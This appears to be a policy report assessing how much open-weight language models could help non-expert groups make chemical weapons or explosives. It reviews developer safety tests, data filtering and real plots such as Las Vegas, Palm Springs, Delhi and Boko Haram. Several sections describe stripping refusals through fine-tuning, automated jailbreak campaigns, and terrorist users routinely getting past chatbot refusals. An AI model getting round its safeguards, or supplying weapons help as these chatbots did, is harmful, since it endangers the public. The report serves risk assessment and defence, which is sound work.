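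Other measures give somewhat longer delays. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a delay of four to seven months in computer security, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The gap may be smaller on public questions because they leak into open models' training data more often, or because developers of open models tune for them more. None of these figures is specific to chemistry.

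### Whether a weaker model is already enough

A three-month delay matters to an attacker only if closed models gained something useful in that time. General indexes rely on hard problems because easy ones no longer distinguish the leading models. But a model from 2024 may do as well as one from late 2026 on questions that textbooks have answered for decades.

Suppose a model must score 60 on some scale of ability to explain a widely published procedure correctly. An open model that scores 80 and a closed model that scores 95 are then equally useful for that task. If working out why a procedure failed takes a score of 90, only the closed model can help, at least until open models catch up. Simple explosives are probably closer to the first case, since people built bombs from printed instructions long before AI. Help with practical skill, which made the largest difference in the worked example,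 is probably closer to the second.

An older model may contain the right fact and still get it wrong fairly often. A small gap in accuracy on single questions can matter for longer procedures. If a model explains each step of an eight-step procedure correctly 90% of the time, it will get all eight right only 43% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 98% per step, it will get all eight right 85% of the time.

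General rankings are also a poor guide to specialised knowledge, so open models need to be tested on each dangerous subject to find out what they can do with it. Reflection AI compared 13 open-weight models for its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Its own model came first on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, eighth on molecular biology and eleventh on a DNA design task. A general ranking would not have predicted all three results.

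### Three assessments by developers

The developers of three open-weight releases have published assessments that differ a good deal in what they cover.

| | gpt-oss | Apertus 1.5 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Modified version tested | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Chemical weapons | No separate results | Manual review of answers | Multiple-choice test and attempts to get past refusals |
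| Explosives | Not covered | Manual review of answers | Included in the attempts to get past refusals |
| Human participants | None | None | 20, in biology only |
| Main comparison | OpenAI's o3 and other open models | The web | Other open models |

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes OpenAI's attempt to make its own model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of AI training and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained that version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in computer security.

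One of the biology tests required long written answers about the stages of a biological attack. The version with its refusals intact scored zero because it did not answer, while the modified version scored above the reference level for human experts. A study of refusals alone would have missed this ability. On finding errors in laboratory procedures, even the specially trained version scored below the experts. At least in biology, then, the model was closer to providing enough help with written knowledge than with troubleshooting.

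The researchers also tested a version of the closed model o3 without its usual refusals. The modified gpt-oss scored lower than this version on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by one point on that one. On outside tests, the two scored about the same. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss generally did better than other open models, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The comparison probably exaggerates its lead, because the researchers had not given the other models the same extra training. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing what was possible.

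The attacker in this study is far better equipped than a non-expert group, so the result is reassuring as an upper limit, provided the researchers got the most out of the model. They acknowledged that they might not have, because they used fairly little training material and didn't try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in "Biological and Chemical Risk". The detailed results in the worst-case study, however, concern biology. The extra training included some chemistry questions, but none of the reported tests was about chemical weapons or explosives. High is also a demanding standard, so a model could fall well short of it and still help somebody make a simple device.

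The study is now 16 months old. When gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. If the best open models are now about three months behind the best closed ones, they have long since passed ChatGPT Agent in general ability, so the result for gpt-oss can't be assumed to hold for them. OpenAI's researchers warned that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

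In July 2026 Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, stated that no major open release had come with a published attempt to remove its own safeguards. OpenAI had published one eleven months earlier, so the statement is wrong as worded. A claim limited to explosives or terrorism would have been easier to defend, because OpenAI's study covered neither. Hadley's statement also has some merit as a description of common practice. Reflection, for example, tested Beam with hostile instructions and in compressed form, but appears not to have reported any test of a version without refusals.

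### Apertus 1.5

The assessment most relevant to concerns about non-expert groups comes from Switzerland. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a pair of models from a project led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, and the smaller has 8 billion, few enough to run on a good home computer.

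The testers imagined a moderately sophisticated attacker who wants to make an indiscriminate weapon at home and asks the model how. They left out biological and nuclear weapons because these require equipment or components that such a person would struggle to get. They questioned the models in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, over several conversations, while pretending to have an innocent interest. They also tested modified versions to find out what information the models could give if they didn't refuse.

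The modified versions produced "realistic-looking recipes". In the cases examined, none contained enough information for someone to make a weapon at home from the recipe alone, and none went beyond what is available on the web. The original models refused less often in Serbian, but this did not change the conclusion, which was based on the information the modified versions could provide.

The design is sensible, but Xu and colleagues report it very briefly. They do not say how many cases the weapons test included, so readers cannot judge how likely it was to miss a dangerous answer. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, also had early access to the models, but Xu and colleagues do not include its findings.

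The standard behind each part of the verdict may miss some uplift. An answer that is not sufficient alone could still help someone who has other sources, and a beginner may still struggle to find information that is "available on the web". Tech Against Terrorism, which used a quick automated search as its standard, judged that some models did go further.

Xu and colleagues tested medium-sized models, and they note that the tests they left out matter more for the most capable ones. Their result is relevant to the many small models that people can run privately, but it provides little evidence about the leading open models, which are much larger and more capable.

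### Beam

Reflection AI's Beam is larger, with about 500 billion parameters, so few individuals could run it on their own equipment. The company rated it "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, which it defines as not materially expanding the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose.

For biology, Reflection ran a small human trial. An outside firm recruited participants who had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used a leading rival open-weight model, and none knew which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model. An expert scored the plans against a list, drawn up by specialists, of 14 things a workable plan should contain. Most of the score depended on how many of these a plan included, and the rest on how far it got through the sequence.

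The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with the rival. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with the rival, so both medians were zero. Most of the difference between the averages came from one person with the rival, who scored 56. Without that person, the rival's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial cannot support so broad a conclusion. It had no group without a model, so it can compare Beam with the rival but cannot show how either compares with an internet search. It was also small. If one novice in ten could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time. One participant without scientific training scored 56, which deserves more attention than it gets in an average. The participant may have been unusually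 able or the model may be capable, and one case is not enough to tell which.

The evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that Beam adds little to the biological risk from existing open models. On most of the other biology tests, Beam scored within the range of rival models. It came first on pathogens, but only one percentage point separated the top five models. Reflection called the added risk "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", which is a reasonable reading of the evidence if one accepts existing open models as the baseline.

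For the chemical assessment, Reflection gave Beam the 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark and used no human participants. Beam answered 62.4% correctly. The models in the comparison scored from 58.6% to 78.2%, and random guessing would score 25%.

Reflection also commissioned the security company Gray Swan to try to get past the model's refusals. An automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each of 50 scenarios in the chemical category. (The breakdown by subject adds up to 150 tasks, 35 of them about explosives, and Reflection doesn't explain why this total differs from 50.) Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the attacker eventually got a harmful answer in some scenarios, though fewer than half. In a separate test of conversations, Beam declined or redirected 86% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, compared with 48%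 to 85% for the other open models.

These are good results for a published model, but they would not carry over to a modified copy, for which only the model's knowledge matters. Reflection's evidence of the model's chemistry knowledge is essentially the multiple-choice score.

Reflection judged that Beam's chemical knowledge remained at "the level of general, publicly available science". The score supports only the weaker claim that people could already download models with at least as much of the tested knowledge.

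### What a chemistry score measures

According to Reflection, the specialists who wrote the chemistry benchmark's questions covered knowledge that is related to chemical weapons or needed as background, and left out anything too sensitive to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the surrounding subject, but not whether it knows the withheld material.

The multiple-choice format also limits what the score means. Recognising a correct answer among four is easier than producing it unprompted, and carrying out a procedure requires many correct answers in the right order. The test has no follow-up questions, so it cannot show whether a model would detect a user's misunderstanding or whether a beginner would understand the answer.

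Models can also get multiple-choice questions right without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of the same benchmark. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Reflection used the complete chemistry set, which may or may not have the same weakness.

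Shortcuts could greatly change how much knowledge a score reflects. A model that knew half of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 62.5%, almost exactly Beam's result. If shortcuts let it get 46% of the unknown questions right, it would need to know only about 30% of the answers to reach the same score. This benchmark is public, so leaked questions could have a similar effect.

The test may also understate the knowledge of models that do better when they reason in writing. Reflection compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, without letting it work through the problem first. But this method makes a refusal less likely to hide a model's knowledge, because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

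With 408 questions, chance alone could move a score by nearly five percentage points either way. Beam's 62.4% is therefore hard to distinguish from the lowest score in the group, but clearly below the highest. The ranking gives some information about marginal risk, but much less about whether a non-expert group could use any of these models to make a chemical weapon. Even the lowest-scoring model might already contain all the knowledge such a group could put into practice.

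### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of filtering training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text with documents about dangerous biology removed.

The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. The weaker filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that stage to 5%. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

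The filtered models knew much less about the target subject, and did no better than chance on a version of the test that did not show them the competing options. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They then trained the finished models on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text about the target subject, and the filtered models still scored low. Less than a tenth as much text had been enough to defeat safeguards that developers add after the main training.

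OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, for which it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Its researchers found no clear difference in biological knowledge between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two findings are compatible, because important facts usually appear in many documents and a model trained on half of them can still learn the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of the relevant documents. But their models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size, and the result may not hold for models many times larger.

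Filtered models can still use information that a user supplies, which matters a great deal for attacks with published instructions. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When given the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models did well, even though they had not memorised the subject. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information.

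The researchers suggest that a model offers little uplift to someone who can give it the right document, because that person could read the document themselves. This is true only if they can understand it, and a filtered model could still explain the difficult passages to a beginner. Filtering would therefore remove the model's own knowledge of explosives but much less of its ability to explain documents about them.

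### Whether filtering suits chemistry

O'Brien and colleagues think their method could work in other fields, but they tested it only in biology. Dangerous virology has its own specialised literature and vocabulary, which makes the relevant documents fairly easy to identify. This is harder in chemistry, because the same substances and reactions appear in accounts of weapons and in writing about medicines, farming, mining and industrial safety. A filter based on key terms would either remove a lot of harmless material or let through much of the dangerous material.

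A second program that judges each document in context could reduce the damage, as it did in biology. It would still have to classify documents such as a safety notice that lists which materials must never come into contact. Firefighters and factory workers need that information, but an attacker might also use it.

Another difficulty is that a model that has learned a lot of ordinary chemistry may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. How much it could work out is unknown and probably differs between subjects. Removing all chemistry would be more reliable, but students, teachers and chemists would lose a useful tool, and many of them would choose another model.

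A narrower filter, which removes detailed instructions for making weapons but leaves the principles in place, might still be worthwhile. Experts would lose little because they can fill the gaps. Novices who relied on what the model learned in training would get vaguer or less reliable answers, and they are the people this kind of defence should target. This effect is plausible, but no published experiment has measured it for chemical weapons or explosives.

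Developers rarely give outsiders the means to check how they filtered their training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies mention filtering without saying precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Reflection removed sexual material and unnecessary personal data from Beam's training text, and plans filters for specific kinds of harm in future models. Apertus is an exception because its developers publish all of its training data, which anyone can search.

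Even very good filtering of training data would affect only new models, and capable models trained on unfiltered chemistry text are already in circulation. If an older model is enough for a simple attack, filtering the data for newer ones will do little to prevent that attack. Filtering would do more to prevent the kinds of help that today's open models cannot yet give reliably.

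## Plots and armed groups known to have used AI

Since the start of 2025, police files and interviews with militants have included a growing number of cases in which an attacker or an armed group consulted a chatbot. Unlike trials with volunteers and tests of chatbots, these cases involve people who intend violence, so they show what such people ask about and which products they choose. They are weaker evidence of how much a chatbot helps, because nobody can find out how the same attack would have gone without it.

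### Two collections of cases

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published the collection *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* on 28 October 2026. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analyse twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the plotters. They concentrate on Europe and North America, where they have identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025. They count only operational use, meaning help with an attack, and leave out the widespread use of AI to make propaganda.

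Tech Against Terrorism, the nonprofit that tested 27 models in July 2026, also keeps a tracker of incidents. Its founder, Adam Hadley, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the tracker held more than 30 cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools, and Hadley linked them to more than 70 deaths. They are public cases of "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", according to the organisation's own description, reproduced in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026).

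The last category makes the tracker broader than ICCT's collection, since mass violence can include attacks with no political motive. The tracker also has no stated regional limit. The two totals can't be added together because the sources differ in scope and probably share some cases.

Neither collection is large compared with terrorism as a whole. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences. Dividing ICCT's eleven plots by either number would not give a valid rate of AI use, because the regions, periods and definitions differ. Police also may not look for chatbot use in every case, or make it public when they find it.

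*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, an earlier collection of cases by Broekaert and Webber (2025), reported rapid growth in such use. Some growth was to be expected even if chatbots gave attackers no help, because more people, plotters included, now use them for everyday questions, and detectives have learned to look for the records. The rising count is good evidence that plotters have taken up chatbots, but it can't show that plots have become more likely to succeed.

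### Why "linked" does not mean "caused"

The tracker counts a death as linked to AI if someone involved in the attack used a chatbot to prepare for it. For the purpose of measuring uplift, the chatbot caused the death only if the victim would otherwise have survived. In principle, chatbots could have caused anywhere from none to all of the 70 deaths in the tracker.

In the worked example, closed chatbots raised a group's chance of success from 1.5% to 2.4%, so nine of every 24 successful attacks by groups with chatbots would not have succeeded without them. If those invented numbers described the real cases, and every attack killed the same number of people, AI would have caused about 26 of the 70 deaths linked to it. If chatbots had not raised the chance of success at all, AI would have caused none of those deaths, but the tracker would still show 70.

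A death toll also misses some of the ways a chatbot can increase or reduce harm. A chatbot could make an attack deadlier without making it more likely, or it could mislead someone who would have done better with a manual. The misled person might kill nobody and so add nothing to the toll.

The three bombings described below killed 14 people, including the attackers, so most of the 70 deaths must come from other cases. Some of those cases may be shootings or stabbings, in which advice about chemistry would have played no part.

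### Las Vegas, January 2025

A truck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025, moments after its driver shot himself. Seven people had minor injuries, and the hotel had almost no damage. According to *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, police found that the driver had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks.

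The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer". Carrier Management (2025) reports that McMahill also said this was the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device". OpenAI replied that the information ChatGPT gave was already public.

Both statements can be true, because a chatbot can help someone with answers that are also available elsewhere, though it may mainly save time. Neither the police nor the company addressed what the man could have done without the chatbot. He was a serving Green Beret, a member of the US Army's special forces, and had deployed twice to Afghanistan. His case showed early on that an attacker would use an ordinary commercial chatbot, but it is poor evidence of how much chatbots help people without training.

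### Palm Springs, May 2025

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the clinic's building. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* states that records from an AI chat application show the bomber researching how to make powerful explosions. The AI Incident Database's *Daniel Park*, an entry named after the man accused of supplying the bomber, attributes the chatbot's use to both men, whereas the department's announcement mentions only the bomber's use. Neither source names the chatbot.

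Prosecutors alleged that the bomber also had help from a second man, who sent him large quantities of an explosive precursor, stayed at his home for two weeks and joined him in "running experiments" in a garage. The two had met in online forums for people who think humans should not have children, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025).

The dates also make it less likely that the chatbot was decisive. The recorded chat took place three days before the visit, at about the time of the first shipments, so the project was probably already under way. The attack came almost four months later, which was enough time to find published information by other means and to practise.

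The department's announcement did not claim that the chatbot's answers were correct, that the bomber followed them or that he would have failed without them. A trial might have revealed more, but the second man died in federal custody within weeks of his arrest, according to *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies* (Weber and Durkin Richer, 2025). As a result, no court ever tested the allegations against him.

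### Delhi, November 2025

The attack near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November 2025 was much deadlier. A car bomb killed the driver and 11 other people and injured 29, according to The Week (2026). India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) attributes the attack to a cell linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. The agency filed a 7,500-page chargesheet against ten people on 14 May 2026, according to IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case*. In June, ThePrint's *NIA chargesheets three more in Red Fort blast case* (2026) described three more accused.

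The NIA alleges that one of the accused, whom it describes as a bomb-maker for the group, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about weapon designs and explosive mixtures. He allegedly consulted online tutorials and AI at each stage of his experiments. These details come from The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026), which relied on another outlet's account of the chargesheet and on unnamed intelligence sources.

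The agency called the man's methods a "democratisation of terror technology", meaning that people without formal training can now get technical guidance from cheap civilian products. This comes closer to claiming uplift for novices than any other official statement about the three attacks. But it covers YouTube as well as ChatGPT, and the published accounts don't separate what he learned from each. Volunteers in the eight-week laboratory trial also rated videos above any single model.

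He also had people to learn from. The Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* reports that the doctor who later drove the car had researched improvised weapons and guided him, and that a second doctor supplied materials. Their medical training did not make them weapons experts, but the cell was larger and better connected than most non-expert groups.

The experiments in the published accounts seem to have mainly involved a different kind of weapon from the car bomb that killed people. If so, ChatGPT helped a member of the cell with part of its programme, and its connection to the deaths is indirect. The headline summary of *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) is easy to read as implying a closer connection, because it cites Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. If the tracker includes the Delhi attack, it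 accounts for roughly a sixth of the tracker's linked deaths.

These are all still allegations. A court may establish what the man asked and what he did with the answers, but it will have no reason to decide whether he could have managed without them.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

A July 2026 study by the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich describes chatbot use by a whole organisation, Boko Haram, whereas court cases usually concern one person's search history. Boko Haram is the common name for a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria that has split into two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State. Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

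Few researchers could have done this. Juelich had worked on the movement for almost a decade and told a reporter that getting people to talk still required building a lot of trust. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reproduces the reporter's article.

The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, refine explosive devices, plan operations and review what had gone wrong. Some requests were fairly mundane, as the title of eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* suggests.

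Juelich was surprised less by the use itself than by how organised it was. Foreign operatives, some with links to the Islamic State, travelled to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders. One session was reportedly attended by 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave help afterwards. Both factions then created specialist units that asked the chatbots questions, passed the answers to commanders and managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

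The chatbots sometimes refused, but former members told Juelich that trained users could usually find a way around this, with help from the outside trainers if necessary. Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards, and the members' accounts cover the successes they remembered more fully than the requests they gave up on. ICCT's article therefore goes too far in taking the study as proof that terrorist groups can easily get past "all guardrails".

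They were convinced that AI had improved their weapons work. Several described more powerful explosives, and one former fighter credited AI with the group's decision to attack with small, coordinated units instead of large ones that took heavy losses. Another told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

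That last remark is relevant to tacit knowledge. If a model's advice can replace some of the dangerous practice, it could help where manuals are weakest. But the remark is one man's opinion, and the study includes no measurements to confirm it.

### How far to trust the interviews

The study presents persuasive evidence that the factions used chatbots in an organised way. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts of training and specialist units, and they are unlikely to have coordinated their stories. Repeated interviews also gave Juelich a chance to notice inconsistencies, although the 57 interviews were with only 27 people.

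The evidence that AI made the factions' weapons better is much weaker. One difficulty is hearsay, because access was restricted and fighters outside the specialist units could have known only what commanders told them about where a new idea came from. A commander might have credited AI with a colleague's suggestion, particularly in a group this enthusiastic about the technology. Former members may also exaggerate what their old organisation could do, or play down their own part in it.

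Members may also have misremembered events, and that risk depends partly on when they were interviewed, which published accounts disagree on. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with descriptions of training that continued into 2025. If those dates are right, some members could have been recalling events from up to three years earlier.

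Even if the members remember accurately, comparing their weapons before and after they began using AI does not isolate its effect, because other things changed in the same period. Juelich notes that AI skills spread along the same routes that have long carried weapons expertise and knowledge of drones between armed groups. The visitors who taught commanders to use chatbots may also have taught them other things, and the group's own technicians gained more experience every year. Either could have led to stronger explosives without AI.

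The study mainly shows how quickly a terrorist organisation can adopt AI. According to HSToday, it does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Juelich's evidence suggests that at least one terrorist organisation was more agile than businesses in adopting AI. By contrast, Hadley had argued in CTC Sentinel that same month that businesses were adopting AI slowly and that terrorist organisations were "not obviously more agile".

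### Why an experienced armed group is different

Boko Haram's factions are the opposite of a non-expert group in nearly every defining respect. Boko Haram has fought the Nigerian state for well over a decade. Its factions hold territory, capture military weapons, raise money and employ people who already know how to make bombs. They can also test devices in places where the police cannot easily intervene.

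This affects the value of the same advice. In the worked example, raising the figure for information from 0.5 to 0.8 added 0.9 percentage points to a non-expert group's chance of success, because the other obstacles remained. Suppose an armed group has 0.9 for materials, 0.7 for practical skill and 0.9 for staying undetected. The same improvement in information then adds 17 points. Even if the group already had 0.8 for information and a model raised it only to 0.9, the gain would be almost six points. (These numbers are invented too.)

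The armed group can also make better use of a doubtful answer. An experienced bomb-maker may recognise a chatbot's mistake, or can compare its advice with what worked last time. In Boko Haram's specialist units, the same few people asked questions day after day, could consult trainers and saw the results. A person working alone has no trainers or earlier results to check an answer against.

In some respects, AI could help a lone beginner more than it helped Boko Haram's factions. A student in Europe may find a chatbot easier to use than a Nigerian commander who needed foreign instructors and a donated laptop. A beginner also has more to learn, so there is more for a model to explain. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much of the factions' experience would carry over, but the fact that AI helped them does not show that it would help a lone beginner to the same degree.

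### Open-weight models in the known cases

The headline totals in the two collections do not separate open-weight models from commercial chatbots, but the individual cases with enough public detail suggest a consistent pattern.

| Case | Tool | Evidence that anyone ran an open-weight model privately |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | None |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Unnamed chat application | Unknown |
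| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT | None |
| Boko Haram factions | Six commercial services | None |
| Chat room supporting the Islamic State, January 2026 | Online service advertised as uncensored | None |

Two of the three attacks involved a named commercial chatbot, and in the third the type of model is unknown. No attacker in the table is known to have used an open-weight model on a private computer. Boko Haram's list includes DeepSeek and Meta, which have both published model weights. But the former members described accounts and subscriptions, so they reached the models through services that companies run and can monitor.

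A news report gives a misleading impression of the last case in the table. On 31 May 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a report on downloadable models that no longer refuse requests, which its station Michigan Public carried online as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The report's examples of how people experiment with altered models include a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a well-known American building. A reader would naturally assume that this person had downloaded a modified model.

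NPR's source was *Extremist Content Online*, a January 2026 report by the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that monitors extremists. The report's account is more modest than NPR's. The user posted what appeared to be a conversation with an online service that has free and paid versions. Nothing in the report suggests that the user ran a model at home. The service may run a modified open-weight model on its own computers, as any company is free to do, but the report doesn't establish this.

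The user also claimed that the paid version would give instructions for making explosives. The project's researchers could not get step-by-step instructions from the free version, but that does not settle what the paid version would do. The anonymous user's claim remains unverified, and no known plot is linked to it. It does show that someone in the chat room was looking for a chatbot that would not refuse.

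404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* describes posts in which the group's founder, Rinaldo Nazzaro, recommended an uncensored model to followers who needed information. He didn't specify what kind of information, and the recommendation has no reported connection to an attack. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) covers an early-stage project to build an AI system devoted to Nazi ideology. Sarah Womer, the analyst who discovered the project, describes it as a tool for indoctrination and recruitment.

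Extremists know that open-weight models exist, and some recommend them, but almost all documented operational use is of ordinary chatbots. One likely reason is that plotters already have the popular apps on their phones. Another is that those apps seem to have answered enough of their questions to leave little reason to look for an alternative. That fits the results of covert tests in which American government investigators got usable attack plans from all four leading platforms.

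### What private use would leave behind

The known cases may also underrepresent open-weight models. Investigators can ask the company behind a commercial chatbot for account details, payment records and conversations, but no company holds such records when someone runs a model on their own computer.

Private use could therefore be more common than it appears. Suppose 100 plotters use commercial chatbots and 20 run a model privately. If half of the chatbot users' conversations become public, but only a tenth of the private users' do, researchers will find 50 cases involving chatbots and two involving private models. Private models will then appear to account for 4% of cases, when the true figure is 17%.

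Still, the lack of known cases is modest evidence that the plotters whom police caught or identified during 2025 rarely ran their own models. Police usually search the computers of people who die in an attack or face trial, and they would sometimes find a language model and the software to run it if these were there. In Las Vegas, investigators were still examining a laptop, a phone and a watch almost a week after the explosion. If most plotters were running their own models, at least a few clear examples should have reached the courts by now.

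The record of known cases is much weaker evidence about late 2026. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions "a lagging indicator", because they reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. The Delhi chargesheet appeared six months after the attack and described preparations begun long before it. By this autumn, the best open-weight models were already far more capable than the chatbots available to the Las Vegas attacker, but anyone who started using one then would probably not appear in any public file until at least 2027.

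## How researchers, developers and governments weigh the evidence

Terrorism specialists have drawn different conclusions from the same short list of plots, tests and trials. Some expect AI to make terrorists slightly more efficient, while others fear that releasing a capable open-weight model could be an irreversible mistake. Companies and governments have still had to set thresholds, and most designed theirs for disasters much larger than a bombing.

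### The sceptics and Hadley's reply

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin made a detailed sceptical case in May 2026, starting from terrorists' preference for cheap, available and reliable methods. They accept that chatbots speed up research, but argue that terrorists could already do that research with ordinary tools, and that a chatbot can mislead them with false answers or leave evidence for the police. When terrorists innovate, they usually find a new use for something ordinary. The three authors found many scenarios in which AI supplies a novel weapon, but little evidence of a workable way to turn a chatbot's answer into one.

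They also argue that terrorists took up newspapers, television and social media early but have been slow to adopt advanced weapons. Political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and later of terrorist cyberattacks. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and attackers meanwhile turned to knives and vehicles.

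This case included an observation by the researcher Thomas Hegghammer that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI, apparently because they had no need for it. Two months later Juelich undercut this point by publishing the interviews with former Boko Haram members, who described organised use since 2023. The claim about novel weapons has held up better, because those members described improvements to weapons the group already had.

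Hadley replied in July 2026, accepting nearly all of this reasoning but drawing the opposite conclusion, that terrorists' preference for ordinary tools is a reason to worry more about open weights. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, Hadley argued, they should like a modified open-weight model on a private computer, because it needs no account and no company can cut them off.

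This is a good answer to anyone who thinks terrorists will ignore AI, but a weaker one to the claim that AI adds little, because terrorists could adopt a tool widely without succeeding more often. The reply also relies on a combination of qualities that current models rarely have. A model that runs on a home computer is cheap and private but makes more mistakes, and Hadley acknowledges that individuals lack the hardware to run the largest open models. He expects somebody to offer a modified one as an online service from a permissive country. Such a service would be easy to use, but its customers would again depend on an operator who could keep records, and the police could infiltrate the service.

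### Positions in between

Daniel Byman, a terrorism specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian take a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which CSIS published in July 2026. They share the sceptics' view that terrorists are cautious about new methods. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade, and a group that tries something new and fails can lose money, time and members. But they also think terrorists are often good at adopting technology that others have developed, and they expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

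Byman and Subrahmanian predict that AI will make people with little skill modestly more competent. They note that many attacks fail because the attackers are stressed, inexperienced or badly organised, and that AI cannot remove these causes. None of the four conditions in the worked example covers attackers losing their nerve. Their only example of an inexperienced person gaining from AI comes from the Delhi chargesheet, so "modest" is an expert judgement, not a measurement. They add that even small gains matter where lone attackers are already a serious threat or a group carries out many attacks.

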